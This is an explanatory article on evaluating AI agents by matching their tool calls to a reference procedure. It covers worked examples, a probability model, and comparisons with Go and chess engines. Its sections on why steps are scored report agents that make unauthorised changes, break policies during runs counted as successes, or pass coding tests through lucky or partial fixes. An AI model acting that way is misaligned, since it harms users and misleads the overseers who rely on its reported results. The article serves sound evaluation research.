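# Scoring an agent against a reference policy when the agent may know better

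## How an agent's steps are scored against a reference procedure

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions to carry out a task. Most current agents consist of a language model connected to software tools that let it search a database, edit a file, send an email or issue a refund. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how agents operate as a loop. The agent observes its environment, retrieves relevant stored information, proposes an action, checks it and executes it. The action changes the environment, and the loop begins again.

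An agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. A programmer may write a policy by hand, or a model may learn one from data. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, including the situations the agent met, the actions it took and the results.

Evaluators can give an attempt an outcome score, which depends only on the result, or a process score, which depends on the steps taken, whatever the result. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an agent that ends by telling a customer it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

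Process scores need a standard of comparison, which evaluators often take from a reference policy. A reference policy is a procedure, human expert or other model that can already do the task. A departure is an action that differs from what the reference policy does in the same situation. An agreement score is a score that rises with the share of the agent's actions that match the reference's.

The reference is competent but imperfect, so a departure from it may be a mistake, a harmless alternative or an improvement. Scoring counts all three as the same mismatch. This matters little while the agent is much weaker than the reference, since most of its departures will be mistakes. It matters more once the agent is as good as the people or scripts that supplied the reference, because it then loses marks when it improves on what they did.

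### The matchers in current use

Several companies that supply tools for building agents include agreement scores, and their definitions are close to one another. A developer writes down a reference trajectory for a test task, usually as a list of tool calls, and the software compares this list with the calls the agent made. Sigler and Nardini (2025), in *Introducing agent evaluation in Vertex AI Gen AI evaluation service*, announced Google's version. The documentation, Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents*, defines five measures that use a reference:

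- Exact match is 1 if the agent made the same calls as the reference in the same order, with nothing added or left out. Otherwise it is 0.
- In-order match is 1 if all of the reference's calls appear in the agent's trajectory in the reference's order. Extra calls in between do not affect it.
- Any-order match is 1 if all of the reference's calls appear, in whatever order, again with extras allowed.
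- Precision is the number of the agent's calls that also appear in the reference, divided by the number of calls the agent made.
- Recall is the number of the reference's calls that also appear in the agent's trajectory, divided by the number of calls in the reference.

Xu also gives a measure called stepwise adherence, which compares the two lists position by position. If the agent took T steps and the reference plan has M, adherence is the fraction of the first min(T, M) positions at which the two actions are the same.

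Other suppliers vary how strictly the agent must match the reference. Microsoft's *Agent evaluators* describes the same exact, in-order and any-order modes, along with precision, recall and their harmonic mean, F1. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, adds a superset mode, in which the agent must make at least the reference's calls, and a subset mode, in which it may make no call outside the reference. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) uses exact match by default, according to its *Evaluation Criteria* documentation. It scores each exchange with the user as 1 or 0 and averages the results. Strands Agents' *Trajectory Evaluator* supplies exact, in-order and any-order matchers to help a language model grade the trajectory against a written rubric.

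Pydantic, another toolmaker, replaces the all-or-nothing in-order match with a graded score. Its software finds the longest sequence of calls that appears in the same order in both the agent's list and the reference list, allowing gaps. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of the agent's list to get precision and by the length of the reference list to get recall, then reports their F1 score.

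Developers also have to decide when two tool calls count as the same. LangChain's default requires the same tool and the same arguments. Pydantic's trajectory matcher compares only tool names, and Amazon Web Services likewise stores the expected trajectory as a list of names. In Google Cloud's sample data, the reference switches off one household device and the agent switches off a different one, but a comparison of names alone would treat the two trajectories as identical.

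### A worked example

Suppose an airline passenger asks for a different seat. The reference procedure makes four calls: A finds the booking, B releases the old seat, C assigns the new one and D sends a confirmation. The agent also has a tool, E, that swaps one seat for another in a single call, so it calls A, E and D. The passenger gets the right seat with one fewer call and is never without a seat during the change.

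Exact match, in-order match and any-order match all give 0, because B and C never appear in the agent's trajectory. Precision is 2/3, because two of the agent's three calls are in the reference, and recall is 1/2, because two of the reference's four calls are in the agent's trajectory. Stepwise adherence compares three positions and gives 1/3, because A matches A, but E does not match B and D does not match C. A check of the final state gives full marks.

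The mismatch between D and C comes only from the alignment. A competent reference policy that found the new seat already in place would send the confirmation next, as the agent did. The agent made one departure by the definition above, but stepwise adherence counts two. A list records only what the reference did along its own route, so it doesn't show what the reference would do after a move it didn't make.

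One agent fails the task by doing A, X, D, where X cancels the whole booking. Another fails by doing A, B, D, which releases the old seat and sends the confirmation without assigning a new one.

| Score | A, E, D (swaps the seat) | A, X, D (cancels the booking) | A, B, D (leaves no seat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, in-order and any-order match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Precision | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Recall | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
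| Stepwise adherence | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Graded in-order match (F1) | 4/7 | 4/7 | 6/7 |
| Check of the final state | pass | fail | fail |

Every matcher gives the same score to the agent that swapped the seat and the agent that cancelled the booking, because it checks only whether the second call was on the list, and neither agent's was. The agent that left the passenger without a seat scores higher than both on every graded measure, because everything it did was on the list.

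Microsoft calls its matching evaluator "task navigation efficiency", and its documentation recommends it for finding unnecessary steps. Yet in all of its modes, it would fail the three-call route against a reference that takes four calls. *M^3-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for tool-using models that handle images as well as text, has a measure called Merge Purity for runs in which a model merges causally distinct subgoals into one step. Such a measure is sensible because, when a later call needs the result of an earlier one, making them together often means guessing. But a single tool can sometimes do both jobs properly, and the shape of the trajectory alone does not show whether the model guessed or used such a tool.

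### Why evaluators look at steps at all

In the example, the final-state check was right about all three agents. People still score steps, mainly because an outcome check covers only what its author thought to check.

A lucky guess is one thing a final-state check can miss. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an assistant that has to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when the thread holds two messages from Alice with that subject. An agent that picks one at random may pass the check without establishing which message the user meant. The benchmark ran 11 models on 201 office tasks, and 12.8% of the runs that met the goal also made a change the user had not authorised. Much of that figure comes from ambiguous requests like this one, where the agent should ask but can't fail the goal because the benchmark sets no goal condition. On the unambiguous tasks the figure was 4.1%, which is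 still enough to do a good deal of damage when an assistant is used daily.

*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 coding-agent runs whose patches passed the tests, and scored each against a merged record of other passing runs on the same task. It classed 122 of them (10.7%) as lucky passes. In some, the agent had repeated similar edits until one worked; in others, it had made a partial fix that the tests did not catch. However, the paper's own breakdown lists 15 of the 122 as valid solutions reached by an unusual route, so about one in eight of the low process scores went to runs that departed from the reference but did nothing wrong.

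Outcome scores can also count a run as a success when the agent took forbidden actions. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined runs on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk for an airline and a retailer. Depending on the model, 27% to 78% of the reported successes involved at least one violation. Violations included misinforming the customer about the rules as well as breaking them. A language model judged the runs, but the researchers read all 131 airline cases themselves and agreed with it in about 94%. Removing the successes with violations changed the ranking. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 scored 68% and Kimi-K2-Thinking 61% before the correction, and 16% and 27% afterwards.

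An agent can also do damage outside the part of the world that the check inspects. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), on agents that operate a computer through its screen, argues that test writers cannot list in advance every way a run might go wrong, such as an unrequested item in a shopping cart, so catching side effects takes a separate pass over the trajectory. Its verifier scores outcome and process separately. A side effect nearly always makes the run fail on outcome, but lowers the process score only in proportion to its seriousness.

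Step checks can also miss errors. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, a Salesforce benchmark of customer-management tasks, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) report a run in which the agent processed the same purchase twice. The run passed the checks on its reply, its actions and their order, and only the final state revealed the error, with 310 loyalty points instead of 155. The benchmark therefore requires a run to pass every check that the task declares. For four systems, grading the reply alone overstated success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points compared with this standard.

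These findings strongly support reading trajectories, but they are weaker evidence for matching them to a script. Cao and colleagues compared the agents' conduct with written policies, and *Task Success Is Not Enough* compared changes to records with a list of authorised changes. In the seat example, a rule against cancelling bookings without a request would flag X but not E.

The appeal of script-matching is more practical. LangChain calls it "deterministic, fast, and cost-effective", because it needs no further calls to a language model. It also suits regression testing, in which developers rerun a fixed set of tasks after changing a prompt, a tool or the underlying model, to check whether anything that used to work has broken. Anthropic advises that agents should pass such a set nearly 100% of the time, so that a fall in the score is a reason to investigate. For this purpose, the reference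 only has to match what the agent did before, even if that procedure was poor, because a mismatch shows the developer where to look.

Anthropic thinks that comparing an agent's steps with a reference procedure is a poor measure of quality. The company's engineers found that checking for particular tool calls in a particular order was too rigid, since agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not anticipate. One of its models failed an airline-booking test with what the company considered a better solution for the customer. The engineers usually advise grading what the agent produced, not the steps it took.

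### Three uses of a reference

Stating what the reference is for resolves some of this disagreement. The reference can serve as the specification, as evidence of competence or as a training signal, and each use calls for a different score.

When the reference is the specification, the steps themselves are required. LangChain gives the example of an agent that must look up the policy before it authorises an action. Strands Agents describes a workflow in which the agent authenticates the user, validates the input, processes the request and logs the action. An agent that skips authentication has failed even if the user is genuine, so a strict matcher is appropriate. However, the list should include only the steps that the rule demands, which are often fewer than those in a full script. Only 164 of the 555 tasks in CRM-Agent-Bench impose an explicit order, although the field has many procedures.

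More often, the reference shows that an expert's way of doing the task works, but not that other ways fail. *ALRM* (2026), a study of language models that control robots, includes an instruction to move all objects to a basket, which can be done equally correctly in any order. A mismatch is then a reason to look more closely, and the score needs to be paired with a check of the outcome. *AD-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising analysis, includes both measures. Experts designated the shortest, most direct solution path for each of its 225 requests, and the benchmark reports how often agents reproduce that path and, separately, how often they reach the right answer by any route.

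*GISAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on geographic data, found a correlation of 0.99 across models between closeness to the reference trajectory and the rate of solving tasks. This supports using agreement as a low-effort way to compare weak models. But the agents performed 68% to 83% of the required operations while solving only 12% to 33% of the tasks, so an agent could have high agreement and still fail most tasks. All of these models were well short of the reference, so the correlation provides no evidence about agents that have caught up with it. The benchmark uses closeness only as a diagnostic, because a task admits many equally valid trajectories.

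The reference can also be a training signal. In imitation learning, developers train a policy on an expert's demonstrations, in the simplest form by rewarding it for choosing the action the expert chose. Xu notes that the standard weakness of this approach is that a small deviation takes the agent into situations the demonstrations do not cover, and the errors compound. The DAgger method is one remedy. It collects corrective demonstrations in the situations the learner actually reaches, which requires a reference policy that can respond in any situation. A stored list of steps cannot do this. Keeping only the demonstrations that succeeded does not guarantee good ones, because, as Sahoo and colleagues point out, training sets selected by test results include lucky passes as well as sound ones.

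A wrong score also does more harm in training than in testing. A low test score for the seat swap misleads the developer, who can still read the trajectory and overrule the score, but a low score in training teaches the agent to stop swapping seats. An agent that learns to agree with the reference in every situation performs exactly as well as the reference.

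## What happens to the score when the agent is right and the reference is wrong

A simple probability model shows how many marks an agent loses by being right where the reference is wrong, and when that loss is large enough for a worse agent to outscore it.

Suppose every situation offers k options, exactly one of which is right. The agent picks the right option with probability a, and the reference policy picks it with probability r. When either makes a mistake, it is equally likely to choose any of the k − 1 wrong options. The agent and the reference make mistakes independently.

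The agent and the reference can agree in two ways. Both may be right, which happens with probability a·r. Or both may be wrong, with probability (1 − a)(1 − r), and pick the same wrong option, which they do one time in k − 1. The expected agreement is the sum:

agreement = a·r + (1 − a)(1 − r)/(k − 1)

Guid's (2010) doctoral thesis on computer chess, *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving*, uses the same formula for a chess program that grades human players.

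With four options and a reference that is right 80% of the time, a perfect agent scores 0.80, because it matches the reference only when the reference is right, while a copy of the reference scores 1.00. An agent that is also right 80% of the time, but makes its mistakes independently, scores 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65.

| Agent | Accuracy | Agreement score | Share of departures where the agent is right and the reference wrong |
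|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5 | 0.43 | 18% |
| Independent | 0.8 | 0.65 | 46% |
| Independent | 0.9 | 0.73 | 66% |
| Perfect | 1.0 | 0.80 | 100% |
| Copy of the reference | 0.8 | 1.00 | no departures |

When the agent's accuracy is 0.5, fewer than one in five of its departures from the reference is an improvement, so an evaluator who treats them all as mistakes is usually right. When the agent is as accurate as the reference, improvements are as common as departures for the worse, and in the remaining 8% of departures both are wrong in different ways. When the agent is more accurate than the reference, most of the marks it loses are for correct choices.

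Even so, the score ranks the independent agents correctly. In the formula, agreement rises with the agent's accuracy at a rate of (kr − 1)/(k − 1), which is positive whenever the reference does better than guessing (r > 1/k). In the example, raising accuracy by ten percentage points raises agreement by about seven.

A reference can rank agents correctly even if it is weaker than they are. Guid gives the example of three chess players who find the best move in 90%, 80% and 70% of positions. The program that grades them finds it in only 70%, and each position has one best move and ten inferior ones. The players' moves match the program's in 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9% of positions. These scores are all far too low, but they put the players in the right order. The third player gains no advantage from being as accurate as the program.

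An evaluator needs more data when the reference is weak. If the reference in the four-option example were right only 40% of the time, agents with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.9 would score 0.36 and 0.38, and an evaluator would need roughly fifteen times as many steps to tell them apart as with the 80% reference. An evaluator who knows the reference's error rate can correct the scores, but the correction also assumes that the agent and the reference make mistakes independently.

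### When the worse agent scores higher

Suppose an agent repeats every mistake the reference makes and adds mistakes of its own in another 10% of situations. It is right 70% of the time and scores 0.90, while the perfect agent still scores 0.80.

An agent can outscore the perfect agent without copying every decision from the reference. If it copies half of its decisions and makes the other half independently with an accuracy of 0.8, it scores 0.83. It overtakes the perfect agent once it copies about 42%.

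When each situation has only one right option, an agent can score above r, the reference's own accuracy, only by repeating some of the reference's mistakes. If the reference is right 80% of the time and an agent agrees with it 95% of the time, the two must make the same mistake in at least 15% of situations. So a very high agreement score can be a warning sign. Shared mistakes are most likely when developers have trained the agent on the reference's demonstrations, since the agent learns the mistakes too.

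The ranking can also fail without shared mistakes if several actions are equally good. Suppose two of the four options are right, and the reference, when it is right, always takes the first of them. A perfect agent scores 0.40 if it chooses between the two at random, and 0 if it always takes the second. An agent that is right only 60% of the time, but always takes the first when it is right, scores 0.52 and so ranks above both perfect agents.

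Exact match requires every step to agree, so these losses grow with the length of the task. If the steps are independent, the chance of a full match is the per-step agreement rate raised to the power of the number of steps. Over ten steps, the perfect agent in the original example fully matches the reference with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%. The independent agent with an accuracy of 0.8 does so about 1.4% of the time. Both agents would fail most tests, while the copy would pass them all.

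A script that developers have checked should be right more than 80% of the time. If it is right 98% of the time at each step, a perfect agent would match it completely in 82% of ten-step tasks but only 36% of fifty-step tasks. Equally good options lower the match rate even when the script has no errors. If three steps each offer two equally good choices and the agent picks between them at random, it matches a flawless script one time in eight.

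### Agreement with professionals at Go

Board games can test this reasoning because winning or losing gives an outcome score that needs no reference. Researchers who build Go programs often measure how well a program predicts the moves of strong human players, which is an agreement score with the humans as the reference.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared two ways of training the same neural network. For any board position, the network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. One copy learned to predict the moves in a database of human games. The other, called AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and learned only from games against itself. At each move, it ran a search that used the network to explore possible continuations, and the search usually found a stronger move than the network's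 first choice. The researchers trained the network to match the results of the search and to predict the winner, which made the next round of searches stronger.

The human-trained network's most probable move matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network. But the self-play program had beaten the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. An evaluator who ranked the two networks by agreement with professionals would have chosen the weaker player.

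A larger self-play network, trained for 40 days, predicted 51.3% of professional moves. This was still less than the human-trained network, even though the larger network was part of the strongest program in the study. Between the two self-play networks, agreement rose with strength, as the formula predicts for agents that have not learned from the reference. The human-trained network had learned what people tend to play, including their mistakes and their preferences among equally good moves.

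Silver and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared network designs. Using one network to predict both moves and winners, instead of two separate networks, slightly lowered the program's accuracy at predicting professional players' moves but raised its playing strength by about 600 Elo points. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four. The researchers attributed part of the gain to more efficient computation.

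These comparisons are imperfect because the prediction rates are for the networks alone, while the playing results are for the networks combined with search. The gaps in agreement are only a few percentage points. The comparisons still show that one program can be much stronger than another while agreeing less with human experts. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to choose previously unknown variations over them.

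The best-known single departure came from the earlier AlphaGo, whose training had begun with human games. In the second game of its match against Lee Sedol in March 2016, it played move 37, which Google DeepMind says had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used. Professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place to win the game (Google DeepMind, 2026). In the fourth game, Lee played move 78, which had the same odds and helped him win. A move-matching score would have marked both moves as errors. But people remember these moves because they worked, so they are not evidence that unlikely moves are usually good.

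### Ranking chess champions with a weaker engine

The main evidence that a fallible reference can rank players stronger than itself comes from chess. In *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions*, Guid and Bratko used the chess program Crafty to compare fourteen world champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz in the nineteenth century to Vladimir Kramnik. Crafty was rated lower than many of the players it graded.

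The researchers analysed 1,397 games from world championship matches, containing more than 37,000 positions. In each position, the chess program Crafty searched 12 plies (moves by one player) ahead, or 13 in the endgame. It gave a numerical value to its own best move and to the move the champion had played. They averaged the differences between these values to get each champion's mean loss. Chess programs measure value in pawns, so a mean loss of 0.10 means that Crafty rated the champion's moves, on average, a tenth of a pawn worse than its own choices.

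The analysis started at the twelfth move, partly because recent champions benefit from a century of progress in opening theory. It also left out positions where both moves had values above +2 pawns or below −2. A player who is clearly winning often chooses a safe move over the best one, and a player who is losing may choose an objectively worse move that gives the opponent more chances to go wrong. Counting these choices as errors would have penalised good judgement.

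José Raúl Capablanca had the lowest mean loss, at 0.1008 pawns, followed by Kramnik at 0.1058. Steinitz was last with 0.2300. Capablanca also had the simplest positions of the fourteen champions, so the researchers estimated how each would have done with the same mix of easy and difficult positions. Kramnik came first in that estimate. To check Crafty, they compared the two players' average losses in each game with the result and found a correlation of 0.89, so Crafty's values were closely related to who won.

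Mean loss uses information that plain move-matching throws away, namely how much a departure costs. If the champion's move is almost as good as Crafty's, it adds almost nothing to the loss, whereas a matcher would count it as a complete miss. Guid's thesis reports both measures for the same games, with a search of 12 plies throughout. They disagree sharply about some players:

| Champion | Matches with Crafty's best move (rank) | Mean loss in pawns (rank) | Average gap between the two best moves |
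|---|---|---|---|
| Kramnik | 59.3% (1st) | 0.107 (2nd) | 0.54 |
| Capablanca | 56.3% (3rd) | 0.101 (1st) | 0.40 |
| Max Euwe | 56.0% (4th) | 0.173 (13th) | 0.60 |
| Steinitz | 50.2% (13th) | 0.226 (14th) | 0.50 |
| Tigran Petrosian | 48.3% (14th) | 0.135 (6th) | 0.41 |

Petrosian matched Crafty least often but had a lower mean loss than eight of the other champions. The last column helps explain this. When the best move is much better than the second best, strong players usually find it. Euwe's positions had the widest gaps, which made matching easier, while Petrosian more often had several moves of nearly equal value. Petrosian also had the third-lowest blunder rate.

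*Chess Performance Benchmarking*, by Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta, describes a similar case, in which Anatoly Karpov shared first place in a strong tournament in Montreal in 1979 with the lowest matching rate of the ten players, 49.9%. The paper's statistical model, which takes account of the alternatives available in each position, predicted a rate of 51.1% for a world-class player in Karpov's positions, compared with an average of 57.5% in recent championship games. Karpov's rate was low mostly because his positions were less clear-cut than usual.

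### Objections to the chess ranking

Søren Riis, a computer scientist and former competitive player, immediately objected to the study. Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, pointed out that if Crafty graded chess programs this way, it would by definition put itself first. Riis argued that Crafty would also tend to rank stronger programs in reverse order, because they behave less like it. Applied to people, the method would show which champion played most like Crafty, and Capablanca's simple style suited it.

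Riis also gave examples of brilliant moves that Crafty marked down. Against Nigel Short, Garry Kasparov played a bishop move that Riis called crushing and possibly the only way to win. Crafty scored it as a loss of more than two pawns and did not rank it among its twenty best moves.

Other readers had objected that Crafty was weaker than the champions it graded. Guid and Bratko replied with the agreement formula and the example of the three players, in a letter sent independently of Riis's article. Their reply answers the claim that a judge must be stronger than the people it judges, but not Riis's objection, because the formula assumes independent mistakes, in which case a stronger program matches Crafty more often. Riis's reverse order can appear only if weaker programs share enough of Crafty's mistakes to outweigh their lower accuracy.

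Guid and Bratko used the chess program Crafty to grade five very strong programs in games against leading human players. The programs' mean losses ranged from 0.062 to 0.090, all lower than Capablanca's, so their scores did not suffer because they were stronger than Crafty. But each program played only four to eight games. Chess programs also have a lot in common, so the low losses may partly reflect mistakes they share with Crafty.

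Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) tested how far the champions' ranking depended on Crafty's strength by repeating the analysis at every search depth from 2 to 12 plies. A shallower search makes a program much weaker; in an early experiment, Ken Thompson found a difference of more than 200 rating points per ply. Yet the champions with clearly different scores kept their order at almost every depth. In 100 random samples of 500 positions per player, Capablanca came first in 95% of the combinations of sample and depth.

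The evidence is much weaker for champions with similar scores. According to Guid's account of these tests, the difference was statistically significant for only 52.7% of the pairs of champions. Changing the search depth also cannot reveal a bias that Crafty has at every depth, because every version evaluates positions by the same rules.

A better test is to use a different program. In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, Guid and Bratko repeated the comparison with three stronger ones, Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3. At every search depth tested, all three ranked Capablanca first, a control group of the other champions second, Euwe third and Steinitz last. Rybka 3's ranking of all fourteen champions was similar to Crafty's, but Kasparov moved ahead of Karpov and Bobby Fischer did significantly better. The researchers took this to mean that a program's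 style can affect the ranking to a limited extent.

Regan and colleagues were more sceptical. They accepted that the results might be nearly right, but thought the tests justified only some of the pairwise rankings, and at lower levels of confidence. They also stressed that mean loss measures a player's difference from the program, not the player's errors. They recommended using several programs, since any one can be wrong and may even have learned from the games of a particular champion.

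The tests are good evidence for a rough ranking, particularly at the top and bottom, but weak evidence for finer distinctions. They are also a favourable case for scoring against a weaker reference. Most of the champions played before strong chess programs existed, and none learned chess by imitating Crafty, so there was less reason to expect shared mistakes than with an AI agent trained on its reference's demonstrations. The samples were also large, and Crafty could evaluate any legal move, which a stored list of steps cannot do.

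Later researchers have had better engines. Friedel (2017), in *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves*, reports that Jean-Marc Alliot used a strong engine on a cluster of 640 processors to analyse 26,000 games by world champions. A stronger engine will mark down fewer good moves by mistake. But with mean loss, as with an agreement score, no player can score better than the engine, because the engine's own choice always has a loss of zero. A player who finds a better move than the engine's can at best avoid a penalty, and in Kasparov's game against Short the penalty was more than two pawns.

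## Looser matching: flexible order, several references and end states

Evaluators can keep the reference they have and require less agreement with it, instead of looking for a stronger one. They might require only some of the reference's steps, ignore steps that change nothing, accept several routes, or check only the result. Each option accepts some good departures from the reference that a strict matcher would reject, but still rejects others.

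### Required and forbidden steps

A short list of checkpoints and a list of things the agent must never do can replace the full script. ToolSandbox, a benchmark with 1,032 scenarios and 34 tools, grades agents on intermediate and final milestones and on forbidden events, according to a comparison of benchmarks in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026).

In the seat-change example, the milestones might be that the agent has found the booking, the passenger has the new seat and the confirmation has gone out. Cancelling the booking would be forbidden. The three-call route that swaps the seat now passes, while the agent that cancelled the booking and the agent that left the passenger without a seat both fail. The swap passes because the milestones describe situations, and it would still fail if they were written as the tool calls "release the old seat" and "assign the new one".

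A milestone can also penalize a good shortcut. If the agent already has the booking details from earlier in the conversation, it doesn't need to look them up again, but it misses a milestone if it skips the lookup.

An author who knows only one route may think that all of its steps are necessary. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead identifies the necessary steps by comparing several plans. A language model drafts the plans from the instruction, the available tools and the starting state. The software discards any plan that names a missing tool or puts steps in a circular order. A step becomes a milestone if more than half of the remaining plans contain it, and a similar vote decides which steps must come before which others. The resulting graph lets the agent complete unconnected milestones in any order.

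Majority voting handles alternatives badly, though. Suppose five plans remain, and three of them release the old seat and then assign the new one. Both steps become milestones, and an agent that uses the swap misses them. If four plans remain and two use each method, neither method has a majority, so the graph doesn't require a seat change. An agent could then reach every milestone by finding the booking and sending a confirmation. DynSTEER also has language models score the steps leading up to each milestone, which might catch this. But the graph needs a branch that accepts either method, and voting on single steps cannot produce one.

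Shi and colleagues report that their scores separate models more clearly than grading each trajectory as a whole. That is weak evidence that the graph accepts valid routes, since a score could also separate models by how conventional their routes are. Shi and colleagues also compared their graphs with ones that experts drew for ToolSandbox, but experts can overlook valid routes too.

DynSTEER can also stop a run early, for example when the agent takes too many actions without reaching the next milestone. Its stopping rules ended 17% to 27% of the ToolSandbox runs, depending on the model. This saves computation, but an agent on an unfamiliar route may be stopped before it can show that the route works.

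Another way to include alternatives is to build the reference from successful runs, as Sahoo and colleagues did for coding agents. This reference contains only routes that some agent has already taken, so a valid but unusual route can still be scored lower.

### Actions that change something

*ARE* (2025), a paper from Meta on a platform for simulated environments, introduced a verifier that separates calls that only read information, such as searching an inbox, from calls that write, such as sending an email. Meta's researchers also use the verifier in Gaia2, a benchmark that gives the agent a simulated smartphone with twelve apps. The agent can read as much as it likes, in any order, without affecting its score.

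For each task, human annotators write down the shortest sequence of write actions that solves it. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, explain how the verifier compares this reference with the agent's own write actions:

1. It counts the calls to each write tool. If the counts differ from the reference's, the run fails.
2. It looks for an agent action to match each reference action. Values such as the identifier of an email must be identical. For free text, such as the body of the email, a language model sees both versions and decides whether they are equivalent.
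3. It checks that the agent had already completed every action on which the matched one depends. Independent actions can come in any order.
4. Where timing matters, it checks that the agent acted no more than 5 seconds before or 25 seconds after the time in the reference.

The run passes if every reference action has a match. The verifier therefore accepts a different search strategy, a different order for independent steps and different wording. It rejects the seat swap at the first check, because the agent made one call to a tool that the reference never used and no calls to two tools that it did use. It also rejects an equally good action taken with another tool. For example, an agent fails if it sends a message through the Messages app when the reference used the Chats app. Froger and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier assumes there are no equivalent write actions, so the benchmark's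 tasks must state the user's preferences clearly enough to leave only one solution.

Some of this strictness is deliberate. An agent that adds a calendar event in the wrong place and then corrects it ends up with the right calendar, but the verifier can distinguish it from an agent that was right the first time. That distinction matters for actions the agent can't undo, such as sending an email.

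The researchers tested the verifier on 450 hand-labelled trajectories, and it agreed with 98% of the labels. By those labels, 99% of the runs it passed deserved to pass (precision), and it passed 95% of the runs that deserved to (recall). However, the labels recorded the verdict that the verifier should have given under its rules, so the test shows that the software applies those rules correctly, but not that the rules accept all good work.

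### The final state

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark, compares the database at the end of the conversation with the state that the reference's actions would produce, rather than comparing the actions themselves. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses airline tasks from the successor to *τ-bench*, describes how this works. The software replays the reference's actions on a fresh copy of the database. The agent passes if its own database ends in exactly the same state and it has told the customer every required fact.

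In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for cheaper versions. If only one of these is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, and wants to know how much each would save. The agent passes if its only change to the database is to return the bottle and its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

This method accepts any route to the target. It also catches some side effects, because any extra change to the database makes the run fail. But it misses faults that don't show up in the database. Yao and colleagues give the example of an agent that issues a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the shop's policy. *AppSci-Bench* has a language model record whether the agent followed the policy, but doesn't count this in the score. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), on improving agent benchmarks, adds that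 checking the final state ignores efficiency and the quality of the conversation.

Yao and colleagues say that a pass may be necessary but not sufficient for success. It is necessary only if no other result is acceptable, so they wrote each customer's instructions to allow only one outcome under the policy, and revised them after trial runs until they saw no ambiguity. A better outcome should then be impossible. An agent that finds one anyway, as Anthropic's model did through a loophole in an airline's policy, fails the test.

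Gaia2 and τ-bench both depend on restricting tasks to those where good agents would finish in the same state. This excludes tasks that leave room for judgement, such as planning a holiday within a budget, because good agents could finish them in many different states. The restriction makes grading reliable, but it removes most of the situations in which a capable agent could improve on the reference.

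### Several rated routes for a self-driving car

Driving rarely has only one right answer, but researchers have often scored driving models by how far the planned path lies from the one the recorded car took. This penalises a safe lane change if the recorded car braked instead. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a set of 4,021 unusual driving scenes from Waymo, introduced the rater feedback score, which uses three paths that people had rated instead of the single recorded path.

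Raters first choose the moment in each scene when the car has to make an important decision. A model generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds, and a selection process narrows them down, usually to fewer than 12. The raters pick three different ones, including at least one they consider appropriate. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. The best path in every scene scores at least 6.

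The software then scores a new plan as follows:

1. It compares the plan's position with each rated path at 3 seconds and at 5 seconds.
2. It draws a rectangle around each rated position. At 3 seconds, the rectangle allows 1 metre to either side and 4 metres ahead or behind. At 5 seconds, it allows 1.8 and 7.2 metres. These limits shrink at lower speeds, down to half size.
3. If the plan is inside the rectangle, it gets that path's full rating. If it is outside, the software multiplies the rating by 0.1^(d − 1), where d is the plan's distance divided by the limit, in whichever direction gives the larger value.
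4. At each of the two times, it keeps the highest of the three results. It averages these and raises any final score below 4 to 4.

For example, suppose a path is rated 10, and a fast-moving car's plan is 1.2 metres to the side of it at 3 seconds and 1.5 metres at 5 seconds. The plan is 20% over the limit at 3 seconds, so it gets 10 × 0.1^0.2, or about 6.3. At 5 seconds it is within the limit and gets 10. If no other path gives a better result, the final score is about 8.2. A plan that is 40% over the limit gets only about 4.

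The score accepts any of the three manoeuvres and allows some variation in how the car carries them out. Among 19 submissions to Waymo's public ranking, Xu and colleagues found that the rater score was only mildly related to distance from the recorded path. WayNet had one of the smallest distances but a much lower rater score than most of the others.

A plan that is far from all three paths gets 4, whatever its quality. In one scene, the rated paths stay in the lane or change lanes, and the model's plan drives fast between them. In another, all three paths turn left and the plan turns right. Both plans probably deserve a low score, but a safe path that nobody had rated would also get 4. A plan also cannot score higher than the best rated path. At an intersection with a cable car, the raters gave their preferred path 8, so 8 is the maximum even for a plan that avoids whatever they took two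 points off for.

The evidence that the score measures good driving is limited. Waymo's researchers tested four versions of one model, each with an addition that they expected to help, and the score rose from 7.14 to 7.39 as expected. However, this test did not compare the score with safety on the road. The score is still in use. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026), which studies models that explain their driving decisions, reports it as an average over eleven types of scene. Developers also use the score as a training reward, as they did for Poutine, the highest-scoring system that Xu and colleagues describe. This encourages a planner to stay close to the kinds of path that raters have approved.

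### How often checks reject valid work

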